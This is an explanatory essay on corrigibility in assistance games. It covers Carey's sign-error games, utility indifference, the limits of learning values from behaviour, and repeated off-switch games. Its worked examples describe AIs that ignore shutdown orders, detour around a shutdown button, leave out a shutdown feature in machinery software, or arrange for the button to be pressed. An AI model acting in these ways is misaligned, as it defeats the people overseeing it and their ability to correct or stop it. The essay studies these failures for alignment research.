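The argument about fully updated deference leads to a bad outcome for people only if the AI's model of their values is wrong from the start. Carey worked out how one such error, a plus sign where there should be a minus, affects an AI that otherwise reasons as the theory of assistance games prescribes. Designers can try several repairs, but most fail.

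### A game with a sign error

Carey's games extend a model called a supervision POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem with several steps in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters. In a supervision POMDP, the AI tries to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward parameter θ. At each step the human orders an action, and the AI either carries it out or does something else. In the original model, the AI always has the right formula for turning θ and an action into reward. Carey drops this assumption and calls the result a supervision POMDP with imperfection. Before play begins, a random draw fixes both θ and the AI's formula, which may differ from the human's. The human can order a shutdown only in states that have a shutdown button.

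The AI uses Bayes' rule to learn about θ from the human's orders. It assumes that the human orders the best action except for random slips, which happen less than 1% of the time. Carey specifies that the AI does not account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

In the first game, which has no button, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The AI has the correct formula with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it has 2 + 52θ instead and values the risky action at 2 or 54.

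An AI with the right formula is easy to direct. Before it hears from the human, it expects −24 from the risky action, and it will take that action only if an order lowers the probability of θ = 1 below 1 in 52. The human can't direct an AI with the sign error, because it rates the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is. If the human orders the safe action, the AI has to conclude that the human made a mistake. That mistake is equally likely under both values of θ, so the order doesn't change the AI's beliefs, however often the human repeats it.

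This does no harm when θ is 0, since the risky action is better then. But 5% of games combine the sign error with θ = 1. In those games the AI ignores every order and the human loses 50, which lowers the human's average reward by 2.5. No outcome gives the human more than 2, so no strategy can bring the average above zero. The best strategy is to order the risky action when θ is 0 and the safe action when θ is 1, which yields an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. If the AI never had the sign error, the same orders would yield 1.5.

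### A button, hard-coded obedience and a detour

Carey next adds a shutdown button. After the AI starts the risky action but before the payoff, the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The button doesn't help, because the faulty AI judges a shutdown order the same way it judges any other order. It expects either 2 or 54 from continuing, both more than 0, so it disobeys.

Designers could take that decision away from the AI by hard-coding it to shut down whenever the human orders it to. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. An error-free AI takes the safe action, which pays 1 and ends the game. A faulty AI starts on the risky course, and the shutdown order stops it at 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. (A human who orders the risky action when θ is 0 can reach 1.45, but Carey asks only whether any strategy comes out above zero.)

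Hard-coding works as long as the AI can't avoid the button. In Carey's next game, the AI can reach the same risky payoff by a detour that never passes through a state with a button. The faulty AI believes that the human wants it to go ahead, but it also knows that people make mistakes. By its formula, an accidental shutdown would lose 2 or 54, so even a very small chance of one makes the detour the better route. The human again can't prevent the loss of 50.

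Designers could also reward the AI for shutting down. Suppose shutdown earns the AI 100, more than the 54 it could get under the faulty formula. It then goes to the button and shuts down, but so does an error-free AI, which could get at most 2 from the risky action. The human avoids the loss of 50 but gains nothing, so the average is 0. That makes the AI useless for this task, although *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends shutdown as a goal on the ground that an AI able to escape control would shut down instead of harming people.

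### Paying the AI just enough

The reward for shutdown could instead be just large enough that the AI doesn't care whether it shuts down. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI rigged with explosives and a person with a finger on the detonator. Most AIs would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. An AI that valued an explosion exactly as much as no explosion would have no such reason, and its designers could arrange this without understanding the rest of its goals. Armstrong's method adds a constant to the value of worlds in which the explosion happens, so that their average value equals that of worlds with the same history up to that point but no explosion. If the AI expects a value of 10 without an explosion and 0 with one, every world with an explosion gets a bonus of 10.

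In the simplest version Carey tries, the AI gets the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on once it had reached the button. If the detour round the button reduces the reward by 0.01, the faulty AI goes to the button and lets the human stop it, so the human can again gain 0.9. If the detour adds 0.01, the faulty AI takes it and the human can lose 50. Carey considers a small increase as realistic as a small decrease, since the AI might find another use for the button's parts.

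The designers could instead keep adjusting the reward for shutdown to match what the AI would get by avoiding shutdown, so that the AI is always indifferent between the two. Its best options would then often be tied. It could break ties by doing what the human says, but it would face a tie whenever it could shut down or change the chance of a shutdown. It would therefore obey in all those situations, and people would lose the benefit of its judgement. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

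Soares and colleagues had already found two other faults in utility indifference. In their version, the AI receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a utility for shutting down properly plus a correction:

correction = E[normal utility, if nobody presses] − E[shutdown utility, if somebody presses].

The correction gives the AI the same expected value whether or not somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this AI shuts down when the button is pressed, and that it would not give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press.

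The AI would not give up even a tiny amount of normal utility to keep its shutdown working either. In the paper's example, an AI writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects a normal utility of 10 if the machines obey shutdown commands and 10.01 if it leaves that feature out. A shutdown in which the machines kept running would score −1,000 on the shutdown utility, but the correction would rise to cancel that loss. The AI therefore compares only 10.01 with 10 and leaves the feature out.

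The AI can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. In another of their examples, a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the AI values this plan at 10. It acts as if pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. An AI without access to its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

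Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reviewed these methods using causal influence diagrams. Utility indifference removes the AI's instrumental incentive to control the shutdown instruction. A variant, causal indifference, also gives the AI a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building successors that disobey, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt found that no existing algorithm gave a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples, though *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has since offered a guarantee for a version of the off-switch game.

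### Why the off-switch theorem does not apply

Carey checks the games against four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. The AI should shut down when somebody presses it, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, and build only successors that also obey. The table shows which condition each repair breaks. An AI that takes the detour also breaks the successor condition, because it in effect turns itself into an AI without a shutdown button.

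| Game | What the faulty AI does | Human's average | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No button | Ignores orders | −1.05 at best | – |
| Button | Ignores the shutdown order | −1.05 at best | Shut down on a press |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Stops when ordered | 0.9 | None |
| Hard-coded shutdown with a detour | Avoids the button | −1.05 at best | Don't prevent a press; obedient successors |
| Reward of 100 for shutdown | Shuts itself down, as does an error-free AI | 0 | Don't cause a press |
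| Indifference, detour costs 0.01 | Stops when ordered | 0.9 | None |
| Indifference, detour gains 0.01 | Avoids the button | −1.05 at best | Don't prevent a press; obedient successors |

This is consistent with the theorem that an uncertain AI gains by deferring to a faultless human, because the proof assumes that the AI's beliefs are correct. An AI with correct beliefs departs from an order only when it expects to do better, and on average it does. An AI with a faulty reward model also expects to do better, but it is wrong. Learning more about θ can't correct this, because the error is in the formula that relates θ to reward. Carey adds that a wrong prior or discount rate could do similar damage.

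Making the AI less sure of θ wouldn't help and would make the AI less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew with the number of actions the AI could choose from.

Uncertainty about the formula would help. Suppose the AI gave the two formulas their true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The safe action is best under only one combination, the right formula with θ = 1. A single order to take that action would therefore make the AI more than 99% sure of that combination, and it would obey. But the designers would have to anticipate the sign error and every other error that could do similar harm. Carey argues that the AI would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that full Bayesian reasoning on that scale is intractable. Designers would use shortcuts instead, and those would also have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings.

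Carey therefore wants a shutdown mechanism that depends on as little of the system as possible. A small module, simple enough for people to verify its code, would watch for shutdown commands and override the AI. Even if the AI's formula, prior or list of available actions was wrong, the AI would need to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL but doesn't do so. Getting the incentives right may be harder than coding the override, since most of the repairs failed because of the AI's incentives.

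### Robots with missing features

Researchers in Russell's group had studied mistaken models a few months before Carey did. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, introduced the supervision POMDP and simulated a repeated version of it. In each round the robot can take any of ten actions, and each action has ten features, which are random numbers. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, and θ is the list of weights. A simulated human who knows θ, but sometimes makes mistakes, orders one of the actions. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest reward under that estimate. Milli and colleagues compared its reward with that of a robot that always obeys.

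"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that an ideal robot with the right model never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it does better if the human makes mistakes. As the robot learns the human's preferences, θ, it obeys less often, until it follows only orders that are the best available.

They then gave the robot the wrong number of features, from 1 to 20, while the human's reward still depended on ten. Missing features made the robot less obedient than it should have been, and it could end up earning less than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant features did little harm. They made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the right model, but it still eventually outperformed the always-obedient one. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of too many features.

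An example shows why a missing feature leads to disobedience. Suppose a robot is choosing between three hotels for Alice and knows only their prices and star ratings:

- a two-star hotel at €100
- a three-star hotel at €150
- a four-star hotel at €200

Alice orders the robot to book the three-star hotel because it is quiet, but the robot's reward model has no feature for noise. The hotel is exactly halfway between the other two in price and stars, so no set of weights on those features can make it better than both. The robot will therefore treat her order as a mistake, perhaps even the first time she gives it.

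Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot whose reward model lacks relevant features can end up "confidently wrong", whereas a robot with irrelevant features in its model eventually learns to disregard them. Filan had said he was nervous about an AI that weighs each order against its own confidence, and would prefer one that just did as he said. Hadfield-Menell answered that the choice depends on how well the designers think they have identified the relevant features. He thought a self-driving car might have enough information to use its own judgement. Where designers are less sure, he favoured having the AI generally defer to people, at least for a long initial period.

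Some errors in the robot's model matter less. Milli and colleagues proved that a wrong estimate of how often the human makes mistakes doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses maximum likelihood, which means it adopts the reward weights that make the human's orders so far most probable. The error multiplies all the weights by the same number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The same error can change what an ideal Bayesian robot does, because that robot balances the orders against its prior.

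### A check on the model, and an error that passes it

A robot that estimates human reward by maximum likelihood can also detect that its model is wrong. After seeing only one order, it will follow that order if any set of weights makes the ordered action best. If the robot has the right features, such weights should nearly always exist, so disobeying the first order suggests that its features are wrong.

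The proposed check works like this:

1. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds.
2. It takes each of those orders separately, estimates the weights from that order alone, and checks whether it would have followed the order.
3. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate of θ.
4. If not, it concludes that it is probably missing features and goes on obeying.

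In simulations, a robot with missing features earned more with this check than without it, and a robot with enough features did just as well as before.

Carey accepts that the check would stop an AI with a working model from carrying out a bad plan, but describes a broken model that passes it. A human repeatedly chooses between a good action and a bad one, and always orders the good one. Because of a programming error, the AI represents both as the same action. Its predictions look perfect during the trial period, since the human always orders the only action in the AI's model. Once the period ends, the AI decides to take that action and, because of the same error, takes the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the AI would ignore shutdown orders forever.

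This shows that the check can miss errors, but it could still catch many of them. It should catch the sign error in Carey's first game if the human and the AI played it repeatedly with the same θ. When θ is 1, the human would keep ordering the safe action, which is never best under the faulty formula, so the AI would fail the check and keep obeying. When θ is 0, the AI would pass, but the risky action would then be the right one. The trial period does little harm in a game where the human can order a safe action each time. A trial would be less useful for an AI that faced a dangerous choice only after the trial had ended, in a situation unlike any in the trial.

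### Is it enough to show that the model could be wrong?

Rohin Shah generally answers such criticism by saying that he expects some misspecification in any system people build, so to be convinced that he should care, he needs to hear how exactly the AI will misbehave, not just that its model is wrong and it might. The researcher he was answering called this a very fair request, but added that designers use their model of an agent both to understand the AI and, inside the AI, to represent people. Designers can revise their own understanding as needed, but the AI's will change only if they have built in a way for it to do so.

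Carey's games satisfy the part of Shah's demand that concerns the mechanism. They identify which symbol is wrong, show why an order gives the AI no information, and trace the steps from there to the loss. They also partly answer David Thorstad, who wanted critics to defend the assumption that an AI would carry on after people begged it to stop. In the game, begging has no effect because both of the AI's hypotheses imply that people would want it to continue.

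We can't learn from the games how likely such an error is or how much damage it would do. Estimating either would require studying a real system. Carey chose the 10% chance of a sign error and the loss of 50. If the chance of an error is q, the human's best average in the first game is 1.5 − 25.5q, which is above zero whenever q is below about 6%. At 1%, the human would gain about 1.25 on average, though an AI with the error would be just as disobedient. With a large enough loss, even a tiny q would make the average negative.

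The simulations by Milli and colleagues come closer to what a designer needs, since they compare different errors and show that some are much worse than others. But they use random numbers for the features and a formula for the human, so we can probably learn more from the direction of the results than from their size.

Both papers also bear on whether assistance games assume the hard case away. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Carey's results, credits Carey with showing that CIRL can be used to formalise the problem of corrigibility. The framework can therefore describe an AI that has the wrong goal and resists correction, even though the off-switch theorem does not cover such an AI. Conferences also accepted such work. Milli and colleagues published their paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also published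 the off-switch paper, and a conference on AI, ethics and society accepted Carey's the following year.

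## Can the true human values be among the AI's hypotheses?

The AI with Carey's sign error ignored orders because it never considered that its formula might be wrong. The theorems about assistance games rule out such cases by assuming realizability. In CIRL, the true θ is drawn from the AI's own prior, so an average over the AI's beliefs is also an average over the cases people will really face. An AI that maximises the reward it expects people to get therefore also maximises the reward they get on average. Without realizability, the same proofs show only that the AI maximises the reward it expects people to get.

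The assumption has three parts, and each can fail separately. The person's true reward function must be in the set the AI considers. The AI must have a correct model of how people choose, given their rewards. And people must actually have a reward function.

### A poor prior and a missing hypothesis

Russell's Bayesian learner, which starts from a weak prior and gradually converges, can recover from a poor prior as long as the true hypothesis starts with some probability. Suppose an AI starts with odds of a million to one against the right hypothesis, and everything it sees people do is four times as likely under that hypothesis as under its only rival. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the right hypothesis by four, so they are about even after ten observations and about a million to one in favour after twenty. But if the right hypothesis starts with a probability of zero,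 it stays at zero, whatever the AI sees.

An AI that lacks the right hypothesis can still become very confident. Suppose a person chooses tea half the time and coffee the other half, but the AI considers only two possibilities, that they choose tea 20% of the time or 70% of the time. If it starts equally confident in both and then sees 100 choices, split evenly, it will favour 70% by about 800,000 to one. Bayes' rule favours whichever hypothesis predicts the evidence best, even if all of them are wrong, and more evidence makes the AI surer of it.

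One remedy would be a prior that leaves no hypothesis out. In a forum discussion, a defender of assistance games pointed out that such a prior is easy to describe in the abstract, because it could include every possible computer program and give shorter ones more probability, but accepted that an AI using it might be intractably difficult to build. A commenter had a more basic objection. Each program is supposed to output the true utility, but the commenter asked what its input would be, and how camera images or memories of past actions could make one program more likely than another.

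A program that only rates how good the world is predicts nothing, so an AI can't check it against observations as it could a program that predicts camera images. It becomes testable only when someone adds a rule for how a person with those values would behave. Even a prior that includes the true values is therefore useless without a model of how people act on them.

### Telling goals from biases

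A person's behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an AI observing the person can separate the two. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

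Suppose Alice eats cake every evening and complains about it afterwards. Most people would say she wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. Other explanations predict the same behaviour, including the complaints.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What an AI would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| To be healthy | Pursues it, but gives in to temptation | Help her avoid cake |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Help her carry on as she is |
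| To do anything except what she does | As badly as possible | Stop her from doing whatever she does |
| Nothing in particular | The same way whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| To be unhealthy | Pursues the opposite of what she wants, with the same lapses | Make her ill |

Observing Alice in more situations wouldn't help, because each of these explanations can account for whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. If an AI acts on a reward function that fits the behaviour, they can't rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible.

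Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Given a description of what Alice does, it takes only a few more lines of code to specify that she wants to do exactly that. The sensible explanation also has to specify her biases and their strengths. The opposite explanation, that she wants to be unhealthy, is about as simple as the sensible one because it only adds two minus signs.

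Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are among the simplest if the programming language is reasonable, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex. They support this conjecture informally, citing the many known biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

People can still guess what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI learn the rest from data. Value learning may therefore be possible, but designers have to supply these assumptions, and no amount of data about behaviour will show whether they chose the right ones.

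Paul Christiano makes a similar point with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do in every situation. Christiano calls it easy because it removes all the practical obstacles, but he argues that nobody knows how to solve it. An AI could use the table to imitate the person, mistakes included, but to do better than the person, it would have to know which entries are mistakes.

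He sees this as the hardest part of any approach based on learning values. Some papers, many from CHAI, try to model human errors realistically, but he isn't persuaded that they address the main difficulties.

### How wrong can the model of human choice be?

If designers have to assume something about how people choose, they need to know how much error they can tolerate. Most work on inferring rewards uses one of three models. The simplest assumes that people always choose the best action. In the Boltzmann model, people choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of an action and β measures how reliably they choose well. If β is 1, a person choosing between an action worth 2 and one worth 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time. The third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people pursue reward but otherwise behave as randomly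 as possible.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each model tolerates when the AI has unlimited data. One of its tests is whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

- An AI that assumes people always choose the best action can go wrong if that assumption is even slightly false.
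- The Boltzmann model passes whenever people take the best action more often than any other, even if the exact probabilities are wrong.
- If the inferred reward function also has to rank all the other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β.
- None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of what actions lead to.

An inferred reward function could fail these tests and still be nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured how far apart two reward functions are, on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They found that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or in predicting the effects of actions can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance they call very large.

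A made-up example shows how such a small error can matter. Suppose an AI thinks that Alice multiplies the value of next year's rewards by 0.9. It could infer that she gets 900 for entering a certain room and loses 1,000 for leaving it a year later. At 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 today, so the two cancel. The AI can't rule them out, because Alice would behave the same way with or without them. But if her true discount factor is 0.91, the loss counts as 910, and the inferred reward function gives her a reason to avoid a room that she doesn't care about. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, avoiding the room would outweigh everything she does care about.

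Small errors in the observed behaviour can do even more damage. In the Boltzmann model, people choose almost at random when little is at stake, so someone who slightly prefers tea behaves almost exactly like someone who slightly prefers coffee. A tiny error in the data can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

These are worst cases. An algorithm biased toward simple reward functions would be unlikely to infer huge rewards for entering and leaving a room. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems. But this helps only if the set still contains the true reward function, and the original problem was how to ensure that it does.

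These papers are also relevant to the charge that conferences prefer convenient assumptions. AAAI and ICLR, two leading AI conferences, accepted them even though they seriously challenge learning preferences from behaviour. Russell himself co-authored *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) with Skalse, Abate and others, on the related question of which reward functions cannot be distinguished using the data.

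### Whether people have a reward function at all

After attending a workshop at CHAI, the alignment researcher Alex Flint wrote that CHAI's approach still makes the strong assumption that people and machines both have objectives. He asked whether an AI could help a rainforest. Its plants and animals compete with one another, so it is hard to see the forest as having a single set of goals, yet people can clearly harm it by cutting down the trees or protect it by preventing that. Flint thought that people are not perfectly unified agents either, and that describing them as agents is only an approximation.

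Rohin Shah replied that only the existing mathematics depends on this assumption, and that someone could probably generalise the work. He doubted that it means anything to help something unless one sees it as pursuing a goal. Flint gave the example of a tree, which people can help by watering it, cleaning parasites off its bark and cutting away dead branches. Shah thought this still fitted his view, because a tree takes in water and produces fruit and seeds, and helping it means making it more successful at that.

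Another participant worried that helping a person might make little more sense than helping a rainforest. Shah thought it shouldn't be too hard to help something that is roughly an agent without causing massive harm. In his view, the hard part is making an AI want to help, since a capable one will know how. But he agreed that the criticism would be correct if the plan were literally to run the optimal strategies for CIRL, mainly because CIRL assumes a fixed reward function and people change. Flint thought a more plausible approach was to find a way of helping that doesn't model people as agents at all, though he said he didn't know how.

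Shah is probably right about everyday help. An assistant can fetch a mixing bowl without a complete theory of what its owner wants. But an AI that maximises its estimate of a reward function depends much more on the function being right, because it may seek extreme outcomes that nobody considered when choosing the approximation.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no utility function can fully represent human values. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function, by contrast, gives every outcome a number, so it must rank one of any two outcomes higher or treat them as exactly equal.

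One of Spizzirri's examples is a content moderation system that must weigh free expression against users' safety. Suppose it has to decide whether to remove a hurtful but honest post, and neither choice is better than the other. If the two choices had equal utility, any small improvement to one, such as a more polite removal notice, would make it the better choice. But someone who finds the decision hard is unlikely to think a more polite notice settles it.

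Designers could give the AI several objectives and have it reject only those options that are worse on at least one and better on none. Spizzirri answers that it must still choose among the rest. It can weight the objectives, which brings back the common measure. Otherwise it must pick arbitrarily or ask people every time, and he thinks asking every time won't work on a large scale. He concludes that assistance games turn a claim about what values are like into a modelling choice, and that designers should look for systems whose values keep developing.

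If Berlin is right, the true reward function can't be among the AI's hypotheses, because there isn't one. The consequences are less clear, because people also have to choose between values they can't compare, and an AI that picked any of the remaining options would be doing something a reasonable person might do. Spizzirri shows that a utility function would leave something out, but that omission wouldn't necessarily cause a disaster.

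Some researchers within the field share this worry. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Shah and Hadfield-Menell among those who have questioned the view that alignment means matching an AI to people's preferences, although it finds that most alignment work is still based on that view.

### Is almost right good enough?

Russell claims that a slightly wrong AI would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. This doesn't require the exact truth to be among the AI's hypotheses. In Astral Codex Ten, he considered a prior that excludes the true utility function, U\*, but includes another, U′, that is 0.1% different. By "0.1% different" he meant that an AI maximising U′ would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they would get from one maximising U\*.

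Russell's claim is hard to dispute, because this definition assumes that the outcome is good. Scott Alexander, whom he was answering, was writing about an AI whose utility function itself differs from the human one by 0.1%. Two very similar functions can still lead to very different outcomes.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose objective includes only some of the things that people value. Because resources are limited, the AI can eventually improve those things only by taking resources from the others. If the AI settles on a final state, everything that the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible level.

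Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the objective contains only two of these, total utility rises at first but eventually falls below where it started, whichever two the designers choose.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simpler example. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the value of the world is x + y. Neither can be below 0, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI told only about happiness raises x to 4.25 and lets y fall to 0. If the world started with 3 of each, its value drops from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to 4.25, so people gain even though the AI ignores half of what they care about.

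The damage depends on how bad the neglected thing can get. If beauty could fall to −100, the same AI would leave a world worth about −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that the loss can be arbitrarily large also assumes that something outside the objective can become bad enough. Neth objects that the theorem therefore doesn't show that people will lose in any particular case. He adds that its main condition excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although an incomplete objective can do harm in those cases too.

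Even in the mild version of Neth's example, omitting an attribute leaves people with only 64% of the best possible value, so it isn't a 0.1% error by Russell's definition. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Russell. But his reply helps designers only if they can predict how good the world will be once a powerful AI has maximised U′, and they can't infer that from a close resemblance between U′ and human values.

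An objective can also be disastrous even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an AI that gets a small reward for something that is useful only as a means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the real goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 100 steps each time, an average of 1 per step. If the objective also gives a reward of 5, a twentieth as much, for every step spent at an intermediate stage, the AI does best by staying there forever, so it never reaches the goal and people get nothing.

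Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove more general results in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one of their examples, an AI controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. The AI agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and an AI could agree with people about all but one and still choose the crash.

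They also consider an AI that cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and the customers' satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues emphasise that they prove only that such value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They expect most natural approximations to human values to be well aligned if they pass a strict enough test. One way to reduce the danger is to have the AI optimise less, for example by choosing at random from the best 10% of actions instead of always taking the best one.

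Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to let people revise the objective. In Neth's example, people who could ask for only one thing at a time might start with plenty of beauty and little happiness. They could ask for happiness until the two were level and then stop the AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent revisions make people better off if the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. They add that the AI must not hinder people from adjusting its objective. So the remedy for an incomplete objective requires an AI that accepts correction, and Russell had hoped that an AI with roughly the right hypotheses would do so.

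Christiano reports that Russell hopes cognitive science will keep pace with AI. If it does, the AI's hypotheses never have to include the true values. Another participant in that discussion agreed that a good enough method would let people safely use more capable AI and gain time, and thought it might even be decisive if AI could do much of the alignment research. But people would have to notice the errors in each model of human values before a machine acted on those errors at scale, and the machine would have to let them install the next model.

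## What happens when the human errs, or knows less than the AI?

An AI with a correct model of what people want can still decline to ask them. The off-switch theorem also assumes that the human never makes a mistake, knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and answers only once, with no drawback to asking. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and each time they found an AI that sometimes acts without asking or ignores an order to stop. These results alone don't support the critics of assistance games, who are concerned about an AI whose refusal harms people. An AI may also refuse because it can serve people better that way.

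### Human error

In the earlier example of an action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 7 and asking a faultless human is worth 9. Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. An AI that expects more mistakes than that will act without asking.

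Most of the loss in the formula, 9 of the 11, comes from the human stopping good actions, and only 2 comes from allowing bad ones. If the human approved everything, deferring would be worth 7, the same as acting without asking. The AI therefore has a reason not to defer only if the human also stops some good actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general formula for an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

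gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here c is the probability that the human overrules what the AI would have done alone, and s measures how quickly the human's chance of approving an action rises with its value. The first term is what the AI gains because the human's choices depend on the action's value. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. An AI is therefore more willing to defer when it is less certain and when the human is better at telling good actions from bad.

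For example, suppose μ is 10. Suppose also that the human approves an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and an action worth −10 about 27% of the time, and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Deferring is then worth about 2.1 more than acting if σ is 20, but about 1.3 less if σ is 10, in which case the AI acts without deferring.

The result doesn't depend much on how a mistaken human is modelled. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, let chance decide whether the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that the irrational human in that version minimises their own utility, which real people don't do. It instead models people who only struggle to distinguish options of similar value, and reproduces the original findings.

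An AI can clearly be right to refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. In the numerical example, deferring to someone who errs 30% of the time is worth 5.7, and that person gains 1.3 on average if the AI acts alone instead. The AI and the human share a payoff, so an AI that maximises it using correct probabilities ignores people only when this is better for them on average.

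The harm comes when the AI's probabilities are wrong. If the AI thinks the human errs 30% of the time but the true rate is 5%, deferring would have been worth 8.45, and acting alone leaves the human 1.45 worse off.

### Repeated play and costly questions

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, tested how far the theorem depends on a single round, a rational human and the AI being able to consult that human without penalty. Freedman had already co-written the paper with Shah and Russell on the benefits of assistance, so this criticism came from inside the field. In this version of the game, the human can order a shutdown but can't force one. The AI can obey, carry on or do nothing for a round.

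In their main example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI can take action a, worth −1 each time, or action b, worth +1. The AI doesn't know these values. It proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, it would obey, because the order means that a is worth nothing or less. With 99 rounds left, it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes b in the next. The human approves, and the AI takes b in every remaining round, for a total of 99. If it had shut down, the total would have been 0.

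The AI disobeyed, but the human is much better off. The human ordered the shutdown only because the game had no other way to reject proposal a. Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If a faultless human still orders a shutdown, the AI can conclude that it has nothing better to offer, so it has no reason to disobey.

Human error is harder to repair. Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when judging a long plan than a single action, so an AI that makes long plans would be more willing to disregard their orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI sees a 95% chance that its current activity is worth +1 a round and a 5% chance that it is worth −1. The human gives the wrong order 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a shutdown order lowers the AI's confidence that the activity is worthwhile from 95% to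 68%, so it carries on. If the human's mistakes are independent, a second order lowers it to 19%, and the AI stops.

So people can persuade this AI by repeating an order, which has no effect on an AI with Carey's sign error. But repetition won't help if this AI thinks that someone who is wrong once will keep being wrong in the same way.

One workaround is for people to approve only plans in which the AI asks before each small, simple step. A commenter on the post doubted that small steps are always easy to judge. For example, someone asked to approve the individual bits that an AI proposes to send over the internet would have no idea what the bits would do.

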